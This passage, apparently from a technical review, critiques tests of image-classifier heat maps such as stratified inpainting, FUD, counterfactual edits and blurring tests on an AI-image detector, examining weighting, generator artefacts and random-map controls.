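The results favour Grad-CAM, but a classifier can switch from "dog" to "wolf" without losing evidence for "dog". Suppose the "dog" logit is 6 and the "wolf" logit is 4. If the generator draws a wolf's face on a patch of lawn and this adds 3 to the "wolf" logit, the classifier will rank "wolf" first at 7. The "dog" logit remains 6, so the lawn did not matter to it, but a map that highlighted the lawn would still count as successful.

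The generator can probably draw a convincing wolf more easily in one compact masked region than in many separate patches. This would favor Grad-CAM, whose bright areas are usually compact, over SmoothGrad and random maps. A central blob of equal area would have been a fairer control because it gives the generator as much room as a Grad-CAM map does.

Stratified inpainting differs from the older tests in its fill, target class, use of patches and weight, so realistic images alone may not explain why it separates methods more clearly.

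### How the weight affects the scores

Cohen and colleagues added the weight to check that a change of class came from the filled region. Let M be the filled region, T the top p of the method's "wolf" map for the original photograph, and T′ the top p of its "wolf" map for the new one. Then

w = |T′ ∩ (T ∪ M)| / |T′|

The weight is high if the new "wolf" map highlights the filled region or places the method had already linked to "wolf". Both "wolf" maps come from the method under evaluation, so the check is circular. If the method makes the same error each time, its maps will agree and the weight will be high.

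A constant map is the extreme case, because T, T′ and M are identical and w is always 1. Now suppose a random method draws an independent map each time. A pixel in T′ has a probability p of being in M and a probability p of being in T. The probability that it is in at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

This is also the random method's expected weight.

| Share of the image masked | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
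|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random maps, drawn independently | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Constant map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a constant map and a random method each change the class to "wolf" in 30% of images when 10% of the image is masked. If the random method's weights do not depend on whether the class changes, the constant map, with a weight of 1, scores 0.30 and the random method scores about 0.06. The whole gap comes from the weights, since the class changes equally often with both. If the random method had reused a single map, its weight would also have been 1.

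The weight may also contribute to the new ranking of real methods. In the class-switch tests, Grad-CAM maps for a network's top two classes often shared most of their brightest pixels, so its maps from before and after the fill probably overlap a lot. SmoothGrad's scattered maps may overlap less and so get a lower weight, even if filling the regions they mark changes the class just as often.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a version without the weight, on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and the methods' scores moved closer together. They present this as a reason to keep the weight, since a useful test should tell methods apart. But a weight that gave consistent maps higher scores would also spread the scores out, whether or not those maps were right. Cohen and colleagues do not give the distance from random without the weight, so it is unclear how much of the 0.49 on ResNet-50 reflects the classifier's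 behaviour. Reporting the unweighted rate of changes to the second class would settle this.

They also ran a user study with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. For each older test, they picked ten images on which that test and stratified inpainting ranked different maps higher, and asked people which map better matched the image and its classification. The 22 participants gave 656 responses and overwhelmingly chose the map that stratified inpainting ranked higher. Agreement among participants was high, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

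This supports only plausibility, though Cohen and colleagues also take it as evidence of faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, and a smooth patch over a dog will usually look more convincing than scattered dots.

### Steering the fill away from the class

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, that a generator may put back evidence for the original class. Its test, FUD, uses a diffusion model, which generates an image from random noise in many small steps.

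FUD keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and replaces the rest with noise. At each step, the diffusion model makes the whole image a little more natural, and FUD then restores the kept pixels to their original values. In the last 5% of the steps, FUD also pushes the fill away from the original class y, so the masked pixels move in the direction

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term points towards images that resemble natural photographs. The second term, which comes from a classifier, lowers the probability of y. Zhu and colleagues add the second term late because a classifier's gradients are unreliable on an image that is still mostly noise.

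FUD repeats this while removing more and more of the low-ranked pixels, and records the classifier's confidence in y each time. A map scores well if confidence stays high, so FUD is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity. It takes about four seconds per image with the usual 100 steps.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the filled images were out of distribution by measuring how well a detector could tell them from ordinary photographs. A score of 0.5 means the detector did no better than guessing.

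| Images from | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to tell from ordinary photographs, but the detector still did better than chance. On ResNet-50, ROAD's noisy blend of surrounding pixels came close to FUD without using a generator.

Confidence also fell more steadily under FUD. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence drops at every step. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, τ rose from 0.22 with ordinary insertion and deletion to 0.69 with FUD. They treat a steady fall as a sign of a reliable test, but confidence can also stay flat for part of a reliable test, for instance while one of two dogs is still visible.

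FUD's images also resembled the original photographs more closely than images from other tests did, which Zhu and colleagues count as another advantage. But a close resemblance can mean that the generator has restored what the test was supposed to remove. *ClickRemoval* (2026), which presents a tool for erasing objects from photographs, raises a related objection to judging erasures by their similarity to the original, since the original still contains the object.

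In one of FUD's own results, half the pixels were removed according to Integrated Gradients, and the filled images still had an SSIM of 0.95 with the originals. The kept pixels were probably scattered finely enough for the generator to reconstruct nearly everything between them. A random half of the pixels might work as well, but if a compact Grad-CAM map kept only the dog's head, the generator would have to invent the rest. FUD may therefore favour scattered maps, while stratified inpainting probably favours compact ones.

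Steering moves pixels against a classifier's gradient, which is also how people make adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that mislead a classifier. A fall in confidence may therefore reflect the steering more than the missing evidence. Zhu and colleagues mention this danger when they explain why they don't run the reverse test, which would keep only the low-ranked pixels, but the test they do run uses the same steering. Their derivation takes the gradient from the classifier under test, although their experimental settings also list a separate classifier for steering. Steering with only a separate classifier would reduce the risk, though adversarial changes made for one classifier often mislead others too.

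Zhu and colleagues tested eleven methods, mostly based on pixel gradients, but not Grad-CAM. The lowest FUD score was 0.208 and the highest was 0.354, for a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts its path from a nearby image with a different predicted class. The method with the best ordinary insertion score came second from last under FUD, so the choice of test affects the ranking. The score table has no random map, so we can't tell which methods did better than chance.

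### How a generator can distort the result

Even a good generator can hide the importance of a region, because it uses the rest of the picture to decide what to draw. Suppose the "dog" probability is 0.90 with the dog's head visible and 0.40 with lawn in its place. The body is still there, so the generator draws another dog's head in eight fills out of ten and lawn in the other two. The average probability is

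0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

The drop is only 0.10, although replacing the head with lawn would lower the probability by 0.50. The 0.10 is correct under Chang and colleagues' definition, which measures what the head adds to the information in the rest of the picture. It does not mean that the classifier hardly uses heads. Averaging over more fills would make the 0.10 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.50.

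Generators can also draw things that the scene gives little reason to expect. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two common failures. The generator may put an unrelated object in the hole, or it may follow the outline of the mask and sometimes draw the removed object again. The second failure is a particular risk when a heat map fits an object closely, because a dog-shaped hole may produce another dog. Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem by training the generator to give similar results when the mask is enlarged or reshaped. A researcher testing a heat map could apply the same idea by repeating the test with a rectangular mask.

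A fill can look realistic and still be wrong. *ERASCORE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic score that compares each part of a fill with the visible scene. In one example, a removal tool filled a hole above a table with copies of balls from elsewhere in the picture. Checking individual patches would have missed the mistake, because each patch of the copies matched something real. The score therefore also checks for whole objects standing in front of the surface that should continue behind the removed object. On 808 test cases, its rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's, the highest of the 30 measures compared. Such a score could help screen out bad fills, but it does not measure whether a fill contains evidence for the class.

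The quality of the fill also depends on which region is kept. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainter removed birds convincingly, but when they kept the bird and masked the background, it pasted feathers and beaks into the surroundings. A test that keeps a map's brightest region and fills everything else can therefore spread class evidence across the image. FUD's steering is designed to prevent this.

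Many diffusion inpainters compress the whole photograph and then rebuild it, which slightly alters the pixels outside the mask in ways that are hard for people to see. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attribute 97% of the shift in the background's fine detail to this step alone. One detector of AI-made images labelled real photographs as fake 91% of the time when they had only been compressed and rebuilt. An ordinary object classifier is probably less sensitive to these traces, but a researcher can easily remove them from the background by pasting the original pixels back outside the mask.

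Traces inside the filled region are harder to remove. The mammography audit corrects for them by subtracting the drop from patches elsewhere. This would cancel the average effect of the generator's texture if the classifier reacted to that texture equally everywhere. It would not correct for differences in what the generator draws, such as a new dog in one hole and lawn in the other.

The problem is worst when the classifier is meant to recognise generated images. Kuturin and colleagues ruled out inpainting for testing their detector's maps because the fill would add the kind of trace that the detector detects. Replacing a generated object with generated lawn, for example, could leave the detector's score unchanged even if the score had depended mainly on that object.

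## Edited images that show which region a model uses

In a masking test, the researcher removes whatever the heat map ranks highest and replaces it with black, blur or generated content. Another approach is to first pick something in the photograph, such as a dog's head, change it with an image editor and run the classifier again. If the score changes, the head matters. The researcher then checks whether the heat map marks the head.

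All mapping methods are tested on the same edited images, so none gains an advantage because the shape of its bright areas happens to suit the fill. The edits can also show whether the classifier uses the dog, while the outline in a location test shows only where the dog is. However, the researcher has to guess which regions might matter. Editing the dog's head can show that the head matters, but it gives no information about whether the lawn does too.

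### Removing findings from chest X-rays

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on six vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Three public datasets supplied 6,170 questions, such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" (an enlarged heart). Each question came with boxes that experts had drawn around the finding, so the correct answer was apparently always yes.

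The researchers filtered the questions separately for each model.

1. They asked the question about the original X-ray and kept it if the model answered correctly.
2. They had RadEdit, an image editor for medical scans, redraw the inside of the boxes without the finding. They kept the question if the answer flipped.
3. They had RadEdit redraw everything outside the boxes, once without the finding and once without any abnormality. They kept the question if the answer stayed the same both times.

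If a model's prediction changes after an edit inside the boxes, this suggests that the prediction depended on something there. The background edits are used to exclude models whose predictions change after any edit.

Of the 37,020 combinations of six models and 6,170 questions, 1,880 (5.1%) passed the filter when the models answered directly and 2,060 (5.6%) passed when they reasoned step by step first. On the ImaGenome dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed the whole filter. A model that answers yes to almost everything would produce this pattern, as would an editor that often fails to remove the finding. The results therefore describe a small, unusual group of cases.

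Xiong and colleagues tested eleven existing attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, attention rollout, occlusion and RISE. For Grad-CAM, they used the model's hidden states as feature maps and chose the layer that worked best on 144 separate questions. They also tested their own method, MedFocus, which blacks out anatomical regions such as the left lung and reports the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer.

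To compare a heat map with the experts' boxes, the brightest tenth of its nonzero values was kept and rectangles were drawn around the connected areas. In the table, overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of these rectangles and the experts' boxes, and precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside those boxes. All figures are percentages for direct answers, averaged over the models.

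| Method | ImaGenome: overlap | Precision | VinDr-CXR: overlap | Precision | PadChest-GR: overlap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 18.3 | 25.9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |

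The comparison had no random, central or edge map, but gradient-weighted attention can roughly serve as a null control. Its rectangles covered at least 99.9% of the area inside the experts' boxes on every dataset, so they probably covered most of the X-ray. Grad-CAM's overlap was lower than that of gradient-weighted attention on two datasets and less than one point higher on the third. Its precision was three to six points higher, so its maps were slightly better than marking almost the whole image, but a fixed box around the lungs might have done as well.

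Converting the heat maps to rectangles may have put them at a disadvantage. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the brightness threshold for three other methods, including occlusion, the average overlap for those methods rose to about 25% or 26%. Gradient-weighted attention already averaged about 26% over the same cases. Xiong and colleagues did not tune the threshold for Grad-CAM.

Precision is arguably the fairer measure, because the edit replaces whole boxes and the model may need only part of one. Occlusion had higher precision than Grad-CAM on all three datasets and higher precision than MedFocus on two. MedFocus had a large lead in overlap on ImaGenome partly because its anatomical regions come from that dataset, which records the location of findings by region.

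Xiong and colleagues ran one control with regions of equal size. Blacking out the region that MedFocus chose cut the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere left it at 0.57. They did not run this control for the regions that Grad-CAM marked, although it would have tested the method's causal validity directly.

Grad-CAM's poor result may not apply to ordinary classifiers, because a vision-language model mixes image tokens with the words of the question over many layers and lacks the simple head that makes Grad-CAM exact for some convolutional networks. Results also varied between models, and on a seventh model, Lingshu-7B, Grad-CAM's overlap on ImaGenome was only 8.9%.

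The filter also shows only that the model needs what is inside the boxes. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also use evidence outside them, so a map that marks something there is not always wrong.

### Swapping in pixels from a matched image

Copying pixels from a matched image of a different class also changes content without leaving a hole. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues searched pairs of real photographs for a pair of regions whose exchange would change the classifier's decision. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, point out that such swaps can leave artefacts. For example, a dog and a wolf in two photographs will rarely have the same pose and lighting.

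Eckstein and colleagues therefore generate the second image. For each pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN, a generator that learns to translate images of one class into the other. A translated dog photograph would show a wolf in the same pose on the same lawn. They keep the two images only if the classifier gives the translated one a probability of at least 0.8 for the new class.

They then copy the region that a map ranks highest from the dog photograph into the wolf picture. Suppose the wolf picture has a "dog" probability of 0.05, and copying the dog's muzzle raises it to 0.80. The muzzle then contains most of the difference that this classifier uses to tell the two pictures apart. Copying a piece of lawn changes nothing, because the lawn is the same in both pictures. The test would therefore miss a classifier's reliance on the lawn, or on anything else the generator did not change.

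The researchers repeat this with larger and larger regions and calculate

DAC = ∫₀¹ [p(m) − p(0)] dm

Here p(m) is the "dog" probability after copying the highest-ranked fraction m of the pixels, and DAC is named after the method. A high score means a small region restores the original class. Random maps also score above zero, because copying the entire photograph always restores "dog". If the probability rose in proportion to the area copied, a random map would get half the highest possible score. The measure therefore needs a null control on the same image pairs.

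Eckstein and colleagues also used the pairs to make new maps, with paired versions of Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input. Their paired Grad-CAM is

L(i, j) = |Σₖ g′ₖ(i, j) · (A′ₖ(i, j) − Aₖ(i, j))|

where A and A′ are the feature maps of the original and translated images, and g′ is the gradient of the new class's score at the translated image. Despite its name, this formula is closer to HiResCAM than to Grad-CAM, because each cell keeps its own gradient.

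On handwritten digits, an artificial dataset and biological images that human experts cannot classify, the paired approach found the features that separate the classes better than any of the ordinary attribution methods tested. However, the paired maps had an advantage because they used the same translated images as the test. An ordinary map for "dog" can also be right and still score badly, because the test is about why the model chose "dog" rather than "wolf".

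### Changing one property in small steps

Even a correct heat map over a dog's coat doesn't show whether the classifier uses its colour, texture or shape. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, separate these by editing one property at a time. They give an image editor an instruction, such as to darken the fur, and increase its strength step by step. Their score is the average size of the slope in the classifier's output:

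E = (1/n) Σₓ |∂f/∂x|

where x is the state of the property at each of n steps. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by about one percentage point per step.

Editing an image in steps can reveal effects that a single before-and-after comparison would miss. In Penzel and Denzler's example, an age classifier is given images of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age may rise while the hair is grey and fall again once it is white, since some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Comparing only the first and last images would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

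One study trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. The first was trained on ordinary photographs, the second only on dark cats and light dogs, and the third only on light cats and dark dogs. An earlier version of the study, Penzel and Denzler (2025), *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, reports that the second and third networks were both more than 90% accurate when the colours matched their training and less than 50% accurate when the colours were reversed.

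For one light-furred dog, darkening the fur flipped the answers of both colour-trained networks but not that of the ordinary network. Darkening the background did not flip any network's answer. The property score for fur colour differed less clearly between the networks, at 0.0099 for the ordinary network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the colour-trained ones.

All the fur and background scores were statistically significant, including the smallest score, 0.00006. The significance test compares the outputs in their real order with the same outputs in random order. It can show that the output changes systematically as the edit gets stronger, but an editing artefact that grows with the edit could produce the same pattern.

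Penzel and Denzler then compared how well their score and heat maps predicted whether an edit would change a network's output. For each heat-map method, they measured how much the map changed between the original and edited images, and they used the threshold that maximised the method's accuracy. The skin-lesion networks distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, and the edit added a colourful patch that appeared only beside the harmless moles in the biased training data.

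| Networks | Property score | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, ordinary training | 86.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Cats and dogs, dark cats in training | 84.3% | 61.4% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| Cats and dogs, dark dogs in training | 82.2% | 64.2% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| Skin lesions, range over four designs | 92.9–95.5% | 78.0–80.3% | 74.9–78.8% | 73.9–76.1% |

Grad-CAM was the best of the six heat-map methods on all four skin-lesion designs but did much worse than the property score. The comparison favours the property score, which uses the network's outputs on the edited images to predict whether those outputs change. The nearly identical results for the ordinary network probably don't show that heat maps work, because if its output changed for only about 15% of the images, always predicting "no change" would be about 85% accurate.

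The experiment shows that similar heat maps before and after an edit are weak evidence that the network's output stayed the same. If an edit to the fur colour switches the output from "dog" to "cat", both maps may correctly cover the fur. The experiment doesn't test whether the original heat map marked the right region.

### When a cue's influence spreads to other cells

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using a visual cue after it is removed inside the network. This does not cast doubt on tests that remove the cue from the image, because a classifier processes each image separately and cannot remember a cue from an earlier version. Wang and Lu analysed only cases in which removing the cue from the image lowered the class logit by at least 0.5.

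Wang and Lu ran each classifier on an original image and on a version without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the original values at the cue's location with the values from the cue-free run, then let the network finish. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

W = (f(x) − f(x with values swapped)) / (f(x) − f(x without the cue))

Suppose a bird on water has a "waterbird" logit of 8, and replacing the water with land lowers it to 5. If swapping the values at an early layer lowers the logit to 5.3, then W is 0.9, so the swap removes 90% of the water's effect. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

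The main tests used images of birds pasted onto land or water, and of cars whose backgrounds and nearby objects usually matched their class. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three consecutive tested layers, typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Swapping a larger area delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

In the transformer, the design guarantees part of this result. Wang and Lu never swapped the class token, and at the end of the network the logit depends only on that token. In the ResNet-50, the result has a direct consequence for Grad-CAM. Its logit is an average over the cells of the class activation map M, so at the last convolutional layer

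W = Σ ΔM / Σ(all cells) ΔM

where ΔM is the change in a cell's value when the water is removed from the image. If W is still 0.2 at that layer, only a fifth of the water's effect passes through the cells over the background, and the rest passes through the cells over the bird. Grad-CAM is exact for these cells, so it would correctly give them the credit. A viewer would see heat on the bird and could wrongly conclude that the water hardly mattered.

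Comparing the network's output before and after editing a cue in the image measures the cue's total effect, regardless of which cells carry it. Changing only the cells at the cue's location in a late layer can miss part of that effect, so even if the output stays the same, the network may still be using the cue through other cells.

### What a valid edit needs

An edit should stay local, because the score may also respond to changes in the rest of the photograph. Wang and Lu measured the average pixel change outside the edited area. When they could assemble the image from separate layers, they allowed a change of at most one brightness level out of 255. When they had to cut out the foreground with segmentation software, they allowed three levels and ignored a narrow border.

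An edit should change only the intended content inside the edited area. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, warn that standard gradient-based methods for changing a classifier's answer tend to produce adversarial examples. When that happens, a changed answer does not show whether the classifier uses the dog's head or fur. They instead search for changes in a compact representation of the image. Using a cycle-GAN trained separately from the classifier also avoids following the classifier's gradients.

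Generated content should be checked separately. For one dataset of dogs in different environments, Wang and Lu generated three versions of each new background and chose the one in which a detector found the least sign of a dog or other animal. They rejected that version if the detector's confidence was still 0.20 or higher. They also inspected 100 image pairs for each dataset and editing method, and revised the method if more than 5% had visible faults.

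Sometimes a physical change can replace image editing. Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable, so the object stayed the same while its orientation changed. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, matched the toys to their correct names best when the toys were side-on.

A valid test also needs a matched control edit, which uses the same editor on the same area but keeps the content that is under test. Wang and Lu's version replaced one water background with another. For the dog's head, the control would be a different dog's head. Suppose the original "dog" logit is 6, a cat's head lowers it to 2, and another dog's head lowers it to 5. The effect of the content is then

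(6 − 2) − (6 − 5) = 5 − 2 = 3

The remaining drop of 1 comes from the editing itself or from differences between the two dogs' heads. The chest X-ray study lacks this control. Its background edits cover a different area, often of a very different size, so they cannot show whether redrawing the boxes was enough to flip the model's answer. Redrawing the boxes with the finding still present would test this.

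Even a well-made edit can appear to have no effect when the image contains redundant evidence, as in the photograph of two dogs. Xiong and colleagues reduced this problem by editing all the boxes for a finding at once. On ImaGenome, findings that covered more than two anatomical regions made up 28% of the original questions and 45% of the cases that passed the filter. If they had edited one region at a time, many of these cases might have failed the filter even though the model was using the finding.

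## A test on edited and generated photographs where no Grad-CAM variant beat a random map

Kuturin and colleagues tested heat maps for a detector of AI-made photographs. They used edited photographs as test images, so that the detector had edits to find, and blurring as the intervention. They blurred patches of each photograph in the order a map ranked them and recorded how far the detector's logit for "AI-made" fell. Most of the maps did better than a random map, but none of the three Grad-CAM variants did.

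### A detector of fake marketplace photographs

Marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which image generators have made easy to forge. Kuturin and colleagues collected 169,751 real review photographs from one marketplace and made 16,776 artificial ones with ten generators. Their detector feeds the central square of each photograph to Perception Encoder, a large pretrained vision transformer. The maps divide this square into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. An attention step then pools the patch tokens into a single list of numbers, giving some patches more weight than others. A small network called the head turns this list, together with 44 hand-designed measurements of fine texture, into the logit. Training on the marketplace photographs changes only the head, because the encoder's weights stay frozen.

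The real photographs arrived as WebP files and the artificial ones as JPEGs, and this difference undermined the first two detectors. The first scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.7254 after the researchers converted the artificial images to WebP. They retrained it with the artificial images converted and the real ones left alone, and it learned to recognise the conversion. The retrained detector gave artificial images in their original JPEG format a median probability of 0.0004 of being AI-made. The researchers then put both classes through the same final conversion. The main results come from a detector trained this way, which I will call the selected detector.

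The selected detector is still affected by how a file is saved. When the researchers saved each image in eight ways, its classification changed for 33% of the images, compared with 59% for the first-fix detector. Even a perfectly faithful map of this detector might therefore mark compression traces in some photographs.

The test used 200 edited photographs, sampled from a collection of 368, and 60 fully generated ones. A generator had inserted an object into about half of the photographs in the collection and repainted a masked area in the rest. The median edit covered 8.4% of the frame. The artificial images in the detector's training data were fully generated, so edits like these were new to it, and it recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs.

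### Seventeen maps against a random one

The researchers rated each map by the average score drop (AOPC) after blurring 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the patches. They normalised the scores for each photograph against the original and a fully blurred copy. If this is the usual kind of scaling, an advantage of 0.10 means that blurring patches in the map's order lowered the score, on average over the steps, by an extra tenth of the drop caused by blurring the whole image.

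The table gives each map's average paired advantage over the random map, with a 95% bootstrap interval in brackets. To compute the interval, the researchers drew 200 photographs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputed the average. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages. A map beats the random one if its whole interval is above zero.

| Map | Advantage on 200 edited photographs | Advantage on 60 generated photographs |
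|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 [+0.148, +0.208] | +0.106 [+0.071, +0.148] |
| Occlusion | +0.176 [+0.139, +0.220] | +0.113 [+0.062, +0.155] |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 [+0.126, +0.197] | +0.078 [+0.056, +0.100] |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 [+0.093, +0.176] | +0.069 [+0.045, +0.096] |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 [+0.088, +0.158] | +0.069 [+0.048, +0.092] |
| Last-layer attention | +0.065 [+0.032, +0.103] | −0.032 [−0.073, +0.004] |
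| LayerCAM | +0.025 [−0.007, +0.074] | +0.015 [−0.005, +0.036] |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to the transformer | +0.006 [−0.034, +0.053] | −0.042 [−0.077, −0.011] |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 [−0.027, +0.036] | −0.016 [−0.038, +0.007] |
| Centre blob | +0.037 [−0.055, +0.098] | −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002] |
| Edge drawing | +0.015 [−0.009, +0.040] | −0.037 [−0.085, +0.005] |

The other six maps were the researchers' own. Four work with irregular regions or unusual patches, and two measure how much each patch contributes when the detector pools its tokens. All six beat the random map on the edited photographs, and three did on the generated ones. Of all seventeen maps, twelve beat the random map on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones.

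Two of the seventeen, the centre blob and the edge drawing, are null controls rather than real attempts at explanation. Of the other fifteen, twelve passed on the edited photographs and only the three Grad-CAM variants failed. This makes their failure harder to attribute to a test that nothing could pass.

Passing this test is also only weak evidence that a map explains the detector's decision. Attention rollout came third on both sets, although it uses neither the logit nor the head. Since the encoder was frozen, the rollout map would be identical with a new head trained to sort the same photographs by product type. The map probably highlights patches that carry a lot of the image's information, and blurring those would disturb many different classifiers. Its advantage over the random map is real, but reveals little about why this detector called a photograph fake. Kuturin and colleagues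 make the same point about their results in general, and state that they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation.

### Whether the gap could be chance

If a map were empty, its interval would still lie entirely above zero about 2.5% of the time. With seventeen empty maps, we would expect

17 × 0.025 ≈ 0.4

false passes on each set of photographs. Twelve and eight are far more than that. Kuturin and colleagues do not appear to have corrected the main results for the number of tests, but a rough correction is easy to try. Allowing for all 34 tests with the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, makes each interval about 62% wider. All twenty passes would survive this. Grad-CAM's result on the generated photographs, where it did worse than random, would not.

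Shared backgrounds probably also make the intervals for the edited photographs too narrow. The full collection of 368 photographs contains only 217 distinct scenes. When the researchers treated each scene as one unit in a separate analysis of location scores, the intervals grew by 5% to 64%. Widening the intervals for the edited photographs by 64% would still leave those for all twelve maps above zero. Applying both corrections at full strength would leave seven above zero, including those for RISE, occlusion, attention rollout, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

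These corrections guard against false passes, but a method may still fail only because there were too few photographs to give an interval that excludes zero. Here the intervals also limit how good the three Grad-CAM variants could be, and none of them overlaps with the interval of any of the three leading methods (RISE, occlusion and attention rollout) on either set of photographs. On the edited photographs, the highest upper end for a Grad-CAM variant is 0.074, for LayerCAM, and the lowest lower end for a leading method is 0.126. On the generated photographs, the corresponding figures are 0.036 and 0.056.

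Two 95% intervals that don't overlap are stronger evidence than they may seem. The standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors:

SE(A − B) ≤ SE(A) + SE(B)

If the intervals are roughly symmetrical and don't overlap, the difference between the two methods is also significant. The random map's score cancels out of that difference because the researchers subtracted the same score from both methods. The difference is therefore probably real, although an interval for it, computed photograph by photograph, would settle the question.

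The Grad-CAM variants are not clearly worse than every map that passed. One of the researchers' pooling maps passed on the edited photographs with an advantage of 0.045 (interval 0.019 to 0.073), and its interval overlaps with those of all three Grad-CAM variants. LayerCAM could have a true advantage of about that size, which the test missed because 200 photographs were too few.

### Why the Grad-CAM variants may have failed

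SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also use gradients and passed on both sets, so gradients don't fully explain why the Grad-CAM variants failed. One of the pooling maps, which is even closer to Grad-CAM, also passed on both sets, with advantages of 0.045 and 0.052. It multiplies each patch's contribution to the pooled list of numbers by the gradient of the logit with respect to that list. This is similar to HiResCAM, since each patch keeps its own signed value. Each map took 146 milliseconds, about as long as Grad-CAM.

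Grad-CAM's averaging does not account for the different weights that the pooling step gives to patches, and LayerCAM's reliance on positive gradients can mislead when token values are negative. Both explanations fit the results, but the study did not test either directly. HiResCAM would have been a good test, but it was not among the seventeen maps. Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM were also absent, and the researchers left out Score-CAM because of the compute it requires.

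The poor result may also be due to how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM to the transformer. Their version produced a blank map for seven of the 200 edited photographs and nine of the 60 generated ones, so its score on the generated set comes from the other 51 images. Another method, which combines attention with gradients, produced a blank map for every image because the software returned attention values not connected to the logit. The researchers noticed this and removed the method from the comparison. A less obvious fault in a Grad-CAM implementation could go unnoticed and be mistaken for a failure of the method itself.

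The Grad-CAM maps were also unstable. In a separate run on 184 images, the researchers added faint noise to each image and compared the pixel rankings before and after. For Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, the worst-case rank correlation was close to zero, which means the noise had reordered the pixels almost completely. Integrated Gradients still beat the random map, so instability alone does not explain why the Grad-CAM variants failed to.

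Kuturin and colleagues attribute the result to the task. They argue that the evidence for an artificial image is fine texture spread across the frame, whereas a dog occupies one place. Nebioglu and colleagues found an extreme case, in which one detector classified 88% of images as fake even after the generated content was replaced with the original pixels, because the reprocessed background remained. But twelve maps did beat a random one, which would be impossible if every patch contained equal evidence. Some patches must matter more than others to this detector, and the Grad-CAM variants did not find them.

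Compact maps may still be at a disadvantage against scattered random patches when the evidence is spread out, as may have happened in the leaf-disease test. On the generated photographs, the centre blob did worse than random by 0.058 and Grad-CAM by 0.042, so the shape of Grad-CAM's bright areas could alone explain its deficit there. Shape can't fully explain the result on the edited photographs, because the researchers' region maps also mark connected areas and passed comfortably.

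### Where the maps landed and what they cost

Each edited photograph comes with a mask showing where the edit was requested, so the researchers could also test how well the same maps located that area. The table gives pixel average precision, where 1 is perfect, and the hit rate in the pointing game.

| Map | Pixel precision | Pointing hits | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble (the researchers' own) | 0.466 | 44.0% | 12.4 |
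| Centre blob | 0.462 | 56.0% | 0.04 |
| Edge drawing | 0.380 | 65.0% | 0.3 |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 42.0% | 2.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 60.5% | 44.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.197 | 30.0% | 9.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.183 | 20.5% | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.180 | 17.0% | 1.0 |
| Random | 0.170 | 7.5% | 0.04 |
| LayerCAM | 0.164 | 8.0% | 0.2 |
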